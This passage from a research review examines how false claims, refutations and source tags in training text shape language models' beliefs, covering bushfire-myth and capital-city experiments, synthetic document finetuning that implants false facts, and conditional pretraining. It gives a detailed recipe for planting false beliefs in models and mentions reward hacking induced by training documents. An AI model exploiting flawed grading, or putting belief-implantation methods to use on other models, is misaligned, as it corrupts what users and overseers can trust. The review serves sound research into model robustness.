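The paper describes the corrected posts without printing them, but several details suggest that they replaced the false claim instead of repeating and rebutting it. Tian and Rizoiu call them corrected versions of the same posts and report that the number and the legal wording changed together. They wrote the corrections themselves and excluded the one post in their source data that rebutted the claim. Models trained on the corrected posts often described people as charged over alleged deliberately lit fires, which also fits this reading.

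If the corrected posts contained only the true account, they resemble the facts-only corrections in human experiments more than the corrections that state the myth. Training on them would then never have pushed the model to predict the words of the false claim, so the result cannot show whether training on a refutation that repeats the claim would push the model towards the myth.

The AAP FactCheck article quotes a post claiming that "183 people get arrested for starting fires" and a tweet by Donald Trump Jr. about more than 180 alleged arsonists. It then gives police figures that contradict the claim, but the word "false" appears only in the verdict at the end, too late to affect how a model learns to predict the claim.

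A fourth condition, in which the 100 passages stated the arson claim and rejected it, would test refutations. If models trained on those passages asserted arson arrests more often than the neutral models, the refutations would have backfired. If models trained on false posts and refutations did so less often than models trained on false posts and neutral text, the refutations would have helped against myths already in the corpus. This second comparison would need its own conditions, because the current experiment did not train any model on false and corrected posts together.

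### Changing the number and the wording separately

The original posts got both the number and the legal wording wrong, so Tian and Rizoiu ran a second experiment to test which error taught the models the arson story. They wrote passages for all four combinations of number (24 or 183 people) and wording (charged over fires allegedly lit deliberately, or arrested for arson). They also included a neutral condition and used three seeds per condition, for a total of 15 training runs. The table gives the results for four prompts written before training, with 12 answers per condition.

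| Number in the passages | Legal wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arson arrests | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Charges | 0 | 5 |
| 183 | Arson arrests | 8 | 5 |
| Neutral text | Neutral text | 0 | 0 |

The legal wording determined whether the models asserted arson arrests, and the number made little difference. On the 12 prompts from the first experiment, the models trained on the arrest wording asserted arson arrests in 14 of 36 answers when the passages gave 24 and in 16 of 36 when they gave 183. The other models never clearly did. The number had a weaker effect on these prompts, and 183 appeared in only 4 of 36 answers in each of the two conditions that used it.

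In the first experiment, only seven of the 15 answers asserting arson arrests gave the figure 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. A check that looked only for 183 would have missed eight of the 15.

However, these answers are not equally misleading. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires, so an answer that "13 people were arrested for arson" gets the legal status wrong but understates the number of suspects. The Press Council mentioned an article that used "arrested" for the same 24 people and did not object to the word. The arrest assertions measure how well the models learned the posts' wording, but they are a less certain measure of how many readers would conclude that arsonists had caused the fires.

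This experiment also does not include refutations, but it suggests a risk in writing them. A page that corrects only the number, for example by saying that police arrested 24 people for arson, not 183, would still train the model on the arrest wording. Even accurate passages taught the models little of the full account. When models were trained on passages with the right number and wording, only one of 12 answers gave the number 24, described the fires as allegedly deliberate, stated the right scope and made clear that the charges were unproven.

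### Decisions based on a half-remembered number

Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models from the first experiment how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires. A fixed rule then compared the number in each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100. The correct number, 24, is below both, so a number above either one produced a wrong decision. Each condition had 16 questions and three training runs, which gave 48 replies and 96 decisions.

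| Training text | Wrong decisions a quarter of the way through training | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 78 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 55 of 96 | 68 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | Not reported in the main comparison | 48 of 96 |

The models trained on false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies on the first test and in 3 on the second. Fifteen of those 22 replies changed to 133, which is above both thresholds and so led to the same wrong decisions. Tian and Rizoiu compare this to fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember the gist of a message for longer than exact details such as numbers.

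The comparison with people may be misleading here. The neutral models, which had never read the false posts, often answered 133 too, and their wrong decisions rose by 13 over the same period, compared with 8 for the models trained on false posts. Training on the false posts therefore did not cause the whole rise, but it does seem to have caused more wrong decisions at the end, 86 against 68. None of the nine final models, including those trained on corrected posts, answered 24.

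### How the capital-city game separates answers from decisions

Most earlier studies of false training text, including the one by Churina and colleagues, judged success by the model's answers to questions about the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu designed their capital-city game to test whether those answers predict decisions. A fixed rule turns the model's seven yes-or-no answers into a choice among eight cities.

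Each city has a code of seven binary digits, and any two codes differ in exactly four places. Question 1 asks whether the capital is one of the four cities whose code has a 1 in the first place, and so on. The model's answers form a code of their own, and the rule chooses the city with the nearest code. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one. Suppose that the model follows the false capital on f of these four and makes e errors on the other three. Its code then differs from the two capitals' codes in

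d(true) = f + e places and d(false) = (4 − f) + e places.

The false capital beats the true one only if f is 3 or 4. If f is 2, they tie, and the rule breaks the tie by the model's confidence. A model that uses the false fact inconsistently can therefore still win the game, or choose a third city that neither fact supports.

The rule explains only part of the difference between the direct probes and the game. After false training, the smallest model chose the false capital in every direct comparison and in 94.5% of choices among eight cities. But on a single question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% after truthful training. Most of the effect disappeared when the question changed form. The direct probes had the model complete sentences much like those in the training text, so they may partly measure how well it memorised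 that text.

The wording of a task can also affect whether a model uses a false fact. Models with 1.5 billion weights answered questions about the currency or continent of a country's capital, either directly or after naming the capital. They gave the false capital's currency or continent in one of 231 cases when they answered directly, and in 63 when they had to name the capital first. One model gave Chile's currency as the peso when asked directly, but when it had to name the capital first, it named Berlin and then gave the euro. Only four of the prompts passed the researchers' strictest checks, so the results show that naming the capital first can bring a false fact into an answer, but not how often this happens.

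A model can also pass the direct test even though its decisions have changed. In a version with 500 false statements per country, two models still preferred the true capital for 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run. In the smaller model, these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one. Before false training, the model had favoured the true capital in these cases by about 18.4 units of log-probability per token, or odds of roughly 100 million to one. Afterwards the margin was 0.15, or odds of about 1.2 to one, which was just enough to pass the test.

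With 1,000 statements per country, false statements made up about 35% of these models' training tokens, compared with 1.76% for the bushfire posts. The gap between answers and decisions may differ at the much lower rates of false statements found in web text.

### What truthful retraining restores

The bushfire study used the corrected posts as an alternative to the false ones and did no retraining. Tian and Rizoiu tested retraining on the capital-city models. Further training on text that did not mention the countries concerned did not remove the false facts. In one study, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

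Retraining on the true capitals restored the direct answers, but models that had been trained on false statements in place of true ones then played the game no better than chance. Before the retraining, these models had won 81–94% of games, even though they gave false answers to direct questions. Afterwards, they chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so they had not reverted to the false fact. Their answers to the yes-or-no questions had become nearly random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% of those where it was not.

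The models also answered only 39.1% of questions correctly when the true and false capitals were in the same group, where having learned the wrong capital makes no difference. Models that had trained on true statements throughout and then received the same retraining got 86.1% right. The retraining seems to have damaged the ability to answer these questions only in models previously trained on false statements. Tian and Rizoiu do not identify the mechanism.

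The researchers planned nine combinations of model and type of fact, but dropped six because the models could not play the game well enough even before false training. In two of the remaining three, some models that had never trained on falsehoods also played poorly after further training. The evidence that false training leaves lasting damage therefore rests on one small model and one type of fact, and it is hard to know how general the effect is.

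When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, retraining also restored most of the decisions. However, the retrained models still favoured the true capital by a smaller margin than models without false training (4.5–5.1 units of log-probability against 12.9–16.8). When told to use the false capital, they chose it in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the other models.

Giving a model the right information in its prompt worked better in some cases. When Tian and Rizoiu supplied the correct distinctions between types of legal action, the models trained on false bushfire posts no longer asserted arson arrests in any of their 12 answers, though three still gave a wrong number of people charged. In a small test with one retrained capital-city model, stating the true capital in the prompt raised its score from 43 to 55 out of 55 games, while adding an irrelevant fact raised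 it only to 44.

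## Implanting false facts with synthetic documents

Tian and Rizoiu trained models on short, repetitive falsehoods, but the models often made little use of them when a question changed form. Synthetic document finetuning aims to make a model use a false claim as it uses facts from pretraining. AI safety researchers want to do this so they can study, for example, how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and measured how deeply each claim took hold.

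The standard documents assert the claim throughout, so the main results show how strongly repetition can teach a model a falsehood when nothing in the new text contradicts it. In some variants, every document opened with a warning that its content was false, which is closer to a refutation.

### How the method works

One of the claims is that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

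1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs that describe a world where the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), propose specific documents of each type, write them, and then criticise and revise them.
3. Put the same short marker at the top of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
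4. Finetune a chat model on the mixture as if it were pretraining text.

The universe context gives the synthetic documents shared answers to questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of the year might change, and without the context the documents could contradict each other about it. A standard run used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each (20 million tokens in total) and 40,000 web pages. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80.

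The training loss skips the marker's tokens, so the model can use the marker to predict the document but is never trained to produce the marker.

Without the marker and the web pages, the model learns that almost any text is likely to be about the claim. A model trained on false documents about the ALS drug Relyvrio might then mention the drug when a user asks about careers in health policy. With the marker, much of this tendency depends on a cue that users never type, as in conditional pretraining. The precautions reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a related effect in the model's activations, and Slocum and colleagues could identify the implanted subject by comparing activations before and after training, even on unrelated web text.

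### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims by how much each one conflicts with what the model already knows.

| Grade | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
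| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

False claims were generally easier to implant when the model already found them plausible. Before training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability alone accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures of belief. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted the results less well.

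### Use in related tasks

The first test of depth is whether the model applies the claim when a question doesn't mention it. Slocum and colleagues gave the cake model programming tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, asked it about safety rules in commercial kitchens, and had it estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

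The study compared synthetic documents with two other methods. One put the claim in the model's prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. The other, mechanistic editing, directly changed selected weights to replace one association with another. Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents both used the claim widely, except for egregious claims in the practical tasks. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. The high scores for events after the training data ends are less informative than the others, because the original model already found many of those claims plausible.

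Other researchers have had more trouble getting models to use what they learned. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, report that their models recalled an implanted fact when asked but often ignored it in tasks where it mattered. The fact came up more readily when they dropped the marker or wrote documents closer in subject to the task. For example, a document about regulators' rules for a particular programming language might affect a task in that language even if a general one about European regulators preferring cautious code did not.

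*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* also found that belief spread unevenly to related statements in two smaller Llama models. Its author estimated belief from the models' activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on the cake documents, belief in the claim rose by 0.53 in the model with 3 billion weights, and belief in related statements rose by 0.27. In the model with 8 billion weights, belief in the claim rose by 0.38, but belief in related statements fell by 0.02. Each set had only 20 statements, so these differences are rough.

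### Resistance to challenge

A model that uses a claim might only be pretending to believe it. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told models they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

Models trained on synthetic documents held to all but the least plausible claims. They often cited details from the universe context and tried to persuade the other model that it was wrong. Models given the claim only in their prompt often gave it up, which Slocum and colleagues take as evidence that prompting does not change the underlying belief. A model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on direct questions but poorly under scrutiny, so direct questions alone cannot distinguish belief from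 role-play.

Having Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference to how often its answers agreed with the implanted claims. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that current training may give models little practice in questioning what they have learned, so later models could behave differently.

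Models behaved less consistently when trained on egregious claims. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, an inconsistency that a single belief score would not show.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, repeated several of these tests on Qwen3-8B with 25 claims. Models trained on one claim each were the most likely to maintain it when a user challenged them. A single model trained on documents about many claims, each document preceded by a tag stating its claim, did nearly as well on some tests of whether it used the claims, but it abandoned them more often when challenged.

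### Internal representation

The third test looks for differences between the network's activations for the implanted claim and for true statements. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on activations from statements whose truth is known. It estimates

P(true) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are numbers fitted to the known statements, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A claim passes if the probe calls it true and also calls the real fact false.

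Most implanted claims passed this probe, except egregious ones. Claims that appeared only in the prompt also passed, even though models gave them up when challenged, so the probe is a weak test by itself. Slocum and colleagues therefore designed a harder test. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama model, added 20 subjects they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 to classify the remaining one. These probes identified most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events.

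A probe could flag a false claim without detecting that the model disbelieved it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than web pages do, and the probes seem to have picked up a feature related to how normal a statement is. The frequent use of these words also made the training easy to expose, because models often named the implanted claim when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs.

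Sutradhar and Roger instead decoded the middle layers into words and measured how strongly terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In a model trained on one false claim, these terms appeared no more strongly for that claim than for true facts, but they still appeared more strongly for other false claims.

The training can still affect a model's judgement more broadly. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the average gap between the probe's scores for plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 in the original 8-billion-weight model. The gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false documents. It stayed the same after training on ordinary conversations but fell to 0.75 after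 training on maths problems, so part of the drop may come from training on an unusual kind of text.

### What makes the documents effective

To find out which features of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues began with documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them with a different aim each time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context or stating its content more directly raised belief substantially. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

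The researchers also varied the apparent credibility of the source by rewriting the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known and credible, fictional but believable, or absent. Belief in the claim was about the same in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday wording lowered belief on some tests, especially one that showed the model detailed accounts of both versions and asked which was more likely to be true. This change also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

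This result is compatible with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models can learn to trust a tag. Their training text showed which tag went with reliable definitions, whereas the finetuning text here didn't show which of the institutions it named were reliable. It would be risky for a corpus builder to assume that a model will discount a myth because it appears on a disreputable website.

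With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more distinct prompts to generate them hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its performance on the tests of indirect use. Simple paraphrases of the universe context taught the model to repeat the claim, but it applied the claim less widely than after training on more varied documents. This could explain part of the gap between direct probes and decisions in the capital-city experiments, where the training statements were short and similar.

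The number of documents mattered most for implausible claims. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and adding more continued to help with egregious claims. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked well for plausible claims. But for an egregious claim about a programming comment, training for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 lowered belief on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

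### Documents that say they are false

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a warning would stop the model from learning the claim. In one version, every document began with a statement that it was synthetic text inserted into training data to make models believe something false. Another version also summarised the claim and identified which parts were untrue. Both warnings lowered belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked about them, so they could understand the warning but seem not to have applied it to what they learned.

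The warning came before the claim, so it could affect every later prediction. This might not be enough, as in the two-weight model of a refutation, because no unmarked text contradicted the claim.

One change did prevent the model from believing the false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction that described the claims and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer answered as if the claims were true. Putting the same kind of instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but did not prevent it for every claim. The researchers suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role and left its normal answers alone, though they did not test this directly.

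### What this implies for refutations

After warning that the text is false, these documents present the claim as true for hundreds of tokens, often with invented studies and experts, whereas a refutation normally goes on to explain the error. The experiment therefore shows that a label may not neutralise a long false document, but it does not show that explaining an error teaches the error.

An implanted claim also takes up a much larger share of the finetuning data than a myth does of ordinary web text. Jia and colleagues counted 46,000 documents in Dolma that link vaccines to autism, slightly more than the 40,000 used to implant one claim, but they are a tiny part of that corpus, and opposing documents outnumber them. The synthetic documents made up half of the finetuning set, came at the end of training, and agreed with one another. If consistency matters as much as Slocum and colleagues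 found, refutations could weaken a myth partly by making the pages that mention it less consistent. However, Slocum and colleagues tested contradictions in the details and did not mix in documents that denied the central claim.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training the model on documents that said a claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. After training, the model acted on harmless claims to a moderate extent and on harmful ones much less. It did not act on the claims at all when the same information was only in its prompt. The documents told the model what it believes, which a normal refutation does not do, so the result may not show that refutations backfire.

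In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, meaning to score well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is graded. The documents did not demonstrate reward hacking, but training on them could increase or decrease it. The results are preliminary and concern behaviour, but they suggest that what a document says about a topic can matter, as well as the fact that it mentions it.

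On the web, the closest equivalents to the disclaimed documents are probably hoaxes reprinted in full under a warning and archives of false articles with a verdict at the top. Corpus builders have more reason to worry about those pages than about a refutation that states the myth once and explains why it is wrong.

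## Tags that mark a source as reliable or unreliable

The warnings on Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents had little effect on models' belief in plausible claims, perhaps because nothing else in the training text showed that documents with such warnings were wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included that kind of evidence in their training text. Their tags were random strings, so a model could learn what a tag meant only by comparing the tagged statements with the rest of that text.

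### One alias, from definition to question

Krasheninnikov and colleagues started with six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, on topics such as occupation and nationality. They replaced the names with random aliases, so a question about Cleopatra became "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". Separate texts, called definitions, linked each alias to a name, and each contained one of two tags.

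In the first stage of finetuning, the model trained on definitions and questions. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag did not. For example, an unreliable definition might link the alias abc to Socrates while the answer to where abc had lived was the UK. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions and answers to confirm or contradict them.

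The alias qwe illustrates the procedure:

1. In the first stage, the model sees about 1,000 aliases whose definitions have the unreliable tag and conflict with the answers.
2. In the second stage, it trains on a definition made up of the unreliable tag, the alias qwe and the name Curie.
3. The researchers then ask "What did qwe do?" A model that had absorbed the definition would answer "Scientist", but in the researchers' illustration it answers "King".

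Across 20 runs, the model used new definitions more when they had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for.

The model learned the definitions about equally well whether they were tagged reliable or unreliable, with nearly identical training loss, but the tags affected how much it used a definition to answer other questions. A model could therefore learn to recite a myth without relying on it, which is what a corpus builder would want from a refutation. The protection was incomplete, since the model still relied somewhat on the unreliable definitions.

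### What strengthens or weakens the effect

In the main experiment, definitions with one tag were always right and those with the other were always wrong. The researchers then made the tags less dependable. When definitions with either tag were right half the time, the model ignored the tags, and it distinguished between them more as they became more informative. When the tags were 95% accurate, the model absorbed false definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than true definitions with the mostly unreliable one, even though it had trained on questions that showed which definitions were true. A model could therefore learn the occasional errors of a source that is usually right.

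The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion weights. The researchers expected this, because a model can detect that a definition is wrong only if it has already learned that Socrates did not live in the UK. On a harder set of questions about films and books, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed the effect. But the effect also appeared weakly in a very small model trained from scratch on aliases for numbers, so it does not require a large pretrained model.

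In the tests of word order, the tags had a clear effect only when the name came last. The rest of the definition could read more like ordinary text. The researchers report that the method also worked when the tag came before a sentence such as "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra".

In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly whom these aliases stood for, the model did better than it did on aliases with the *reliable* tag. This result remains unexplained. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to distrust one tag, but then it should have done equally well with the new and reliable tags. When the researchers combined the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. Measuring a tag's effect therefore requires comparing it with unfamiliar or untagged text, as well as with another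 tag.

The researchers offer a partial explanation for the main effect. Each training text pushes the model's weights in some direction. After the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag pushed the weights in a direction closer to that of the matching questions and answers than definitions with the unreliable tag did. Learning a definition with the reliable tag therefore tended to improve the answers, even without training on the questions. The researchers also trained a probe on the model's activations while it answered a question, and the probe could not identify which tag the alias's definition had used. This suggests that the model discounts a definition when it learns it, instead of recalling the tag when it answers.

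The effect may depend on training settings as well as on the text. It weakened when the model processed more examples per training step and nearly vanished when each step used the whole dataset. However, the model also performed worse overall in those runs, so the cause is unclear.

### Two sources that contradict each other

In the alias experiments, no alias had conflicting definitions. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested a case closer to a myth and its refutation. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a named source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model what the remaining 20 chatbots did.

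| Share of unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that agreed with TechNews on the other 20 chatbots |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

The model learned which outlet to follow and applied this to chatbots for which it had no other evidence. When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model agreed with it 92% of the time. A model that considers one answer 75% likely and always gives its most likely answer would agree 100% of the time, so the 92% is not necessarily a sign of overconfidence. The 60% in the first row, where neither outlet was more reliable, could reflect chance or a slight initial preference for TechNews on technical matters.

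The result covers only recall, because the model had to say what a chatbot did. Early experiments in which it had to behave like the chatbot were inconclusive. Direct answers and decisions differed in the capital-city game, so a model might identify the right claim and still act on the wrong one.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, extended this to invented newspapers. They finetuned LLaMA-2-7B on conflicting biographies of fictional people, each beginning with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, they added biographies without a source that agreed with one of two groups of newspapers. When the added biographies agreed equally often with each group, the model showed no preference between the groups on people without added biographies. When most of them agreed with one group, the model came to prefer that group's claims.

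In these experiments, the model learned to trust sources that agreed with the rest of the training text, whether or not their claims were true. A model could learn to trust a conspiracy site in the same way if most of the training text on the site's subject agreed with it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about common misunderstandings.

Li and colleagues also found that the model had preferences before finetuning. It assigned a higher probability to a newspaper-style claim than to a conflicting claim in the style of a novel 64% of the time, and to a correctly spelled text over a misspelled one 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that apparent credibility made little difference to an implanted belief, but their documents all supported the same claim, so their model never had to choose between sources.

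A tag also has to work on subjects where the model has seen no evidence of the tag's reliability. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained very small models on equations written by invented speakers, using operators that each had a true meaning and a false one. When some speakers were truthful about every operator, the models could extend a new speaker's truthfulness to operators they had not seen that speaker use. When speakers were each truthful about different operators, the models did not do this reliably. By analogy, if a site is reliable on medicine but not on history, a model may learn little about which of the site's other claims to accept.

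### What "this is a myth" would need

The experiments suggest that, whatever the marker, a model learns to discount marked claims only if doing so improves its predictions elsewhere in the training text. In the alias experiments, it improved predictions of the questions and answers. If no other text bears on the marked claims, the loss does not train the model to treat the marker as a sign of falsehood. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the results of both Krasheninnikov and Berglund as inference to an explanation, in which the model works out how reliable a source must be to account for the other text.

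The two-weight model of a refutation shows how the reward could work. When m, the weight tied to the marker, started at 0, one training step on a refutation raised the unmarked probability of "10%" from 0.20 to 0.36. If earlier training had instead set m to 3.58, so that the model already gave "10%" a probability of 0.90 after the marker, the same step would raise the unmarked probability only from 0.20 to 0.22. To reach that starting state, the model needs unmarked text that contradicts the myth.

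Finetuning on unwanted behaviour can work in a similar way. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added instructions to training prompts that explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour, then removed the instructions after training. The models learned less of the behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the quantity

A = ln P(response | prompt with the instruction) − ln P(response | neutral prompt).

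If A is large, the instruction already accounts for the response, so training should have less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction. This might protect against learning familiar myths, because a model that has already learned a myth can predict it from "It is a myth that". An obscure falsehood would be hard to predict even after the marker, so training would change the weights more. This argument extrapolates from behaviours to facts, and the protection is limited even for behaviours. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts.

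Random tags have no meaning until finetuning supplies one, but a pretrained model has already seen "myth" and "false" in many contexts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the effect of such prior meaning in a small experiment that skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the two tags. Questions about whom an alias stood for showed that the model had absorbed the "is" statements more, but this advantage disappeared on questions about attributes such as the country where the person had lived. This is the closest of these tests to a refutation, and it suggests that the ordinary meaning of a negation protects direct answers better than indirect ones.

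Without a marker or other contrary evidence, a model may have no general tendency to reject falsehoods. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared with one correct solution and one wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model, with 86 million weights, assigned the correct solution 59% of the two solutions' combined probability. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, models of all sizes assigned the correct solution 44–49%, close to the 50% expected from frequency alone. Another false rule left a small preference for the correct solution, so the outcome depends partly on the rule. A popular myth resembles a consistent rule more than a random error, since nearly all pages that repeat the brain myth give the same 10% figure.

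Many web pages contradict the claim that vaccines cause autism without using the word "myth", and a model could learn from such pages that claims after "It is a myth that" tend to be false, and so discount them. But some writers use the phrase to reject true claims. If they did so often on a subject, the phrase would become less informative there and might lead a model to discount the truth. These experiments don't show how often the phrase would have to be right on real pages for a model to learn this, because the researchers tested only artificial tags.

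Teaching a marker's meaning can also take many examples. Sutradhar and Roger studied the opposite case, training a model to accept any claim inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. With no such training, the model acted on an unseen false claim, without citing the tag, 9% of the time on simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. They also included true claims so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. This precaution makes sense only if models learn what a tag means from the text that follows it.

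Even when a reliability label is in the prompt, models often give it the wrong weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions and told them how often a source was right. Both shifted towards the answer of a source described as right 0% of the time, although they should have moved away from it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model followed wrong advice 1.3% of the time when the source's stated reliability was 20% and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%, while Qwen3-32B followed it at similar rates whatever the stated reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at weighing the reliability of sources.

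Marking trustworthy text may be more useful than marking untrustworthy text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, mostly biographical facts not worth memorizing. Putting a special token before the useful text let the model learn much more of it, and the researchers expected a token on the junk to help less. But the junk in that experiment did not consist of popular falsehoods repeated many times in the training data. For a myth, the equivalent would be to mark pages that state the correct account, including refutations that explain the error.

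## Labelling documents during pretraining

Most of the experiments on tags finetuned an already pretrained model. Conditional pretraining adds the labels from the start. A rule or a classifier gives each text a label c, the corpus builder places c in front of the text x, and the model trains on the loss −ln P(x | c). It therefore learns what texts with each label tend to look like. Whoever runs the model later starts the prompt with the label they want. The myths stay in the training data, and the builder hopes the model will assert them only after the label given to texts that assert them.

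### One myth under two labels

For example, suppose the invented corpus of 1,000 texts about the 10% myth also contains 200 plain texts that read "We use all of our brains." Of the 400 refutations, 250 begin "It is a myth that" and 150 end with "This is false". The builder puts the label "debunked" before the 600 texts that assert the myth, and "reliable" before the refutations and the plain texts. The table gives the probabilities that an ideal predictor would learn for texts that begin with "We".

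| Label before the text | "We" continues with "only use 10% of our brains" | "This is false" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| "Debunked" | 600 of 600 (100%) | 0 of 600 (0%) |
| "Reliable" | 150 of 350 (43%) | 150 of 150 (100%) |
| None | 750 of 950 (79%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |

After the "reliable" label, the model never asserts the myth, but in 43% of these texts it repeats the myth's wording before denying it. A developer could avoid this by labelling sentences instead of whole texts. Even inside a refutation, "We only use 10% of our brains" would then be labelled "debunked", and "This is false" would be labelled "reliable".

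The last row assumes that the builder left a random sample of the texts unlabelled. Without a label, the predictor averages over the labels that the text could have had:

P(w | t) = Σ P(c | t) · P(w | c, t),

where t is the text so far, w is the continuation, and the sum runs over the labels c. After "We", "debunked" has a probability of 600/950, or 63%, and "reliable" has the other 37%. The result is 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.43 = 0.79, which is what the model would have learned without any labels. If every training text had a label, an unlabelled prompt would be a context that never occurred in training, and the model's answer would depend on how it generalises.

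A company that runs its own chatbot can put "reliable" in front of every conversation, but people who download a model's weights may not know that the label exists. The developer could protect them by leaving only reliable texts unlabelled, so that the model's default behaviour resembles the second row of the table.

### Good and bad sentences

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) pretrained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence, or each line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. They then had the model write text after a "good" token. They compared this method with ordinary pretraining, filtering out low-scoring documents, and three methods that changed the loss.

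Labelling reduced the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model also kept most of its general ability, which the researchers measured partly by how closely its text matched GPT-3's. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted text on all three tasks, but on two of them it lowered general ability more than any other method did.

Labels worked better when they were present throughout pretraining. The model's score for revealing personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout and 0.0018 when they were introduced halfway through the data. Introducing them even later widened the gap.

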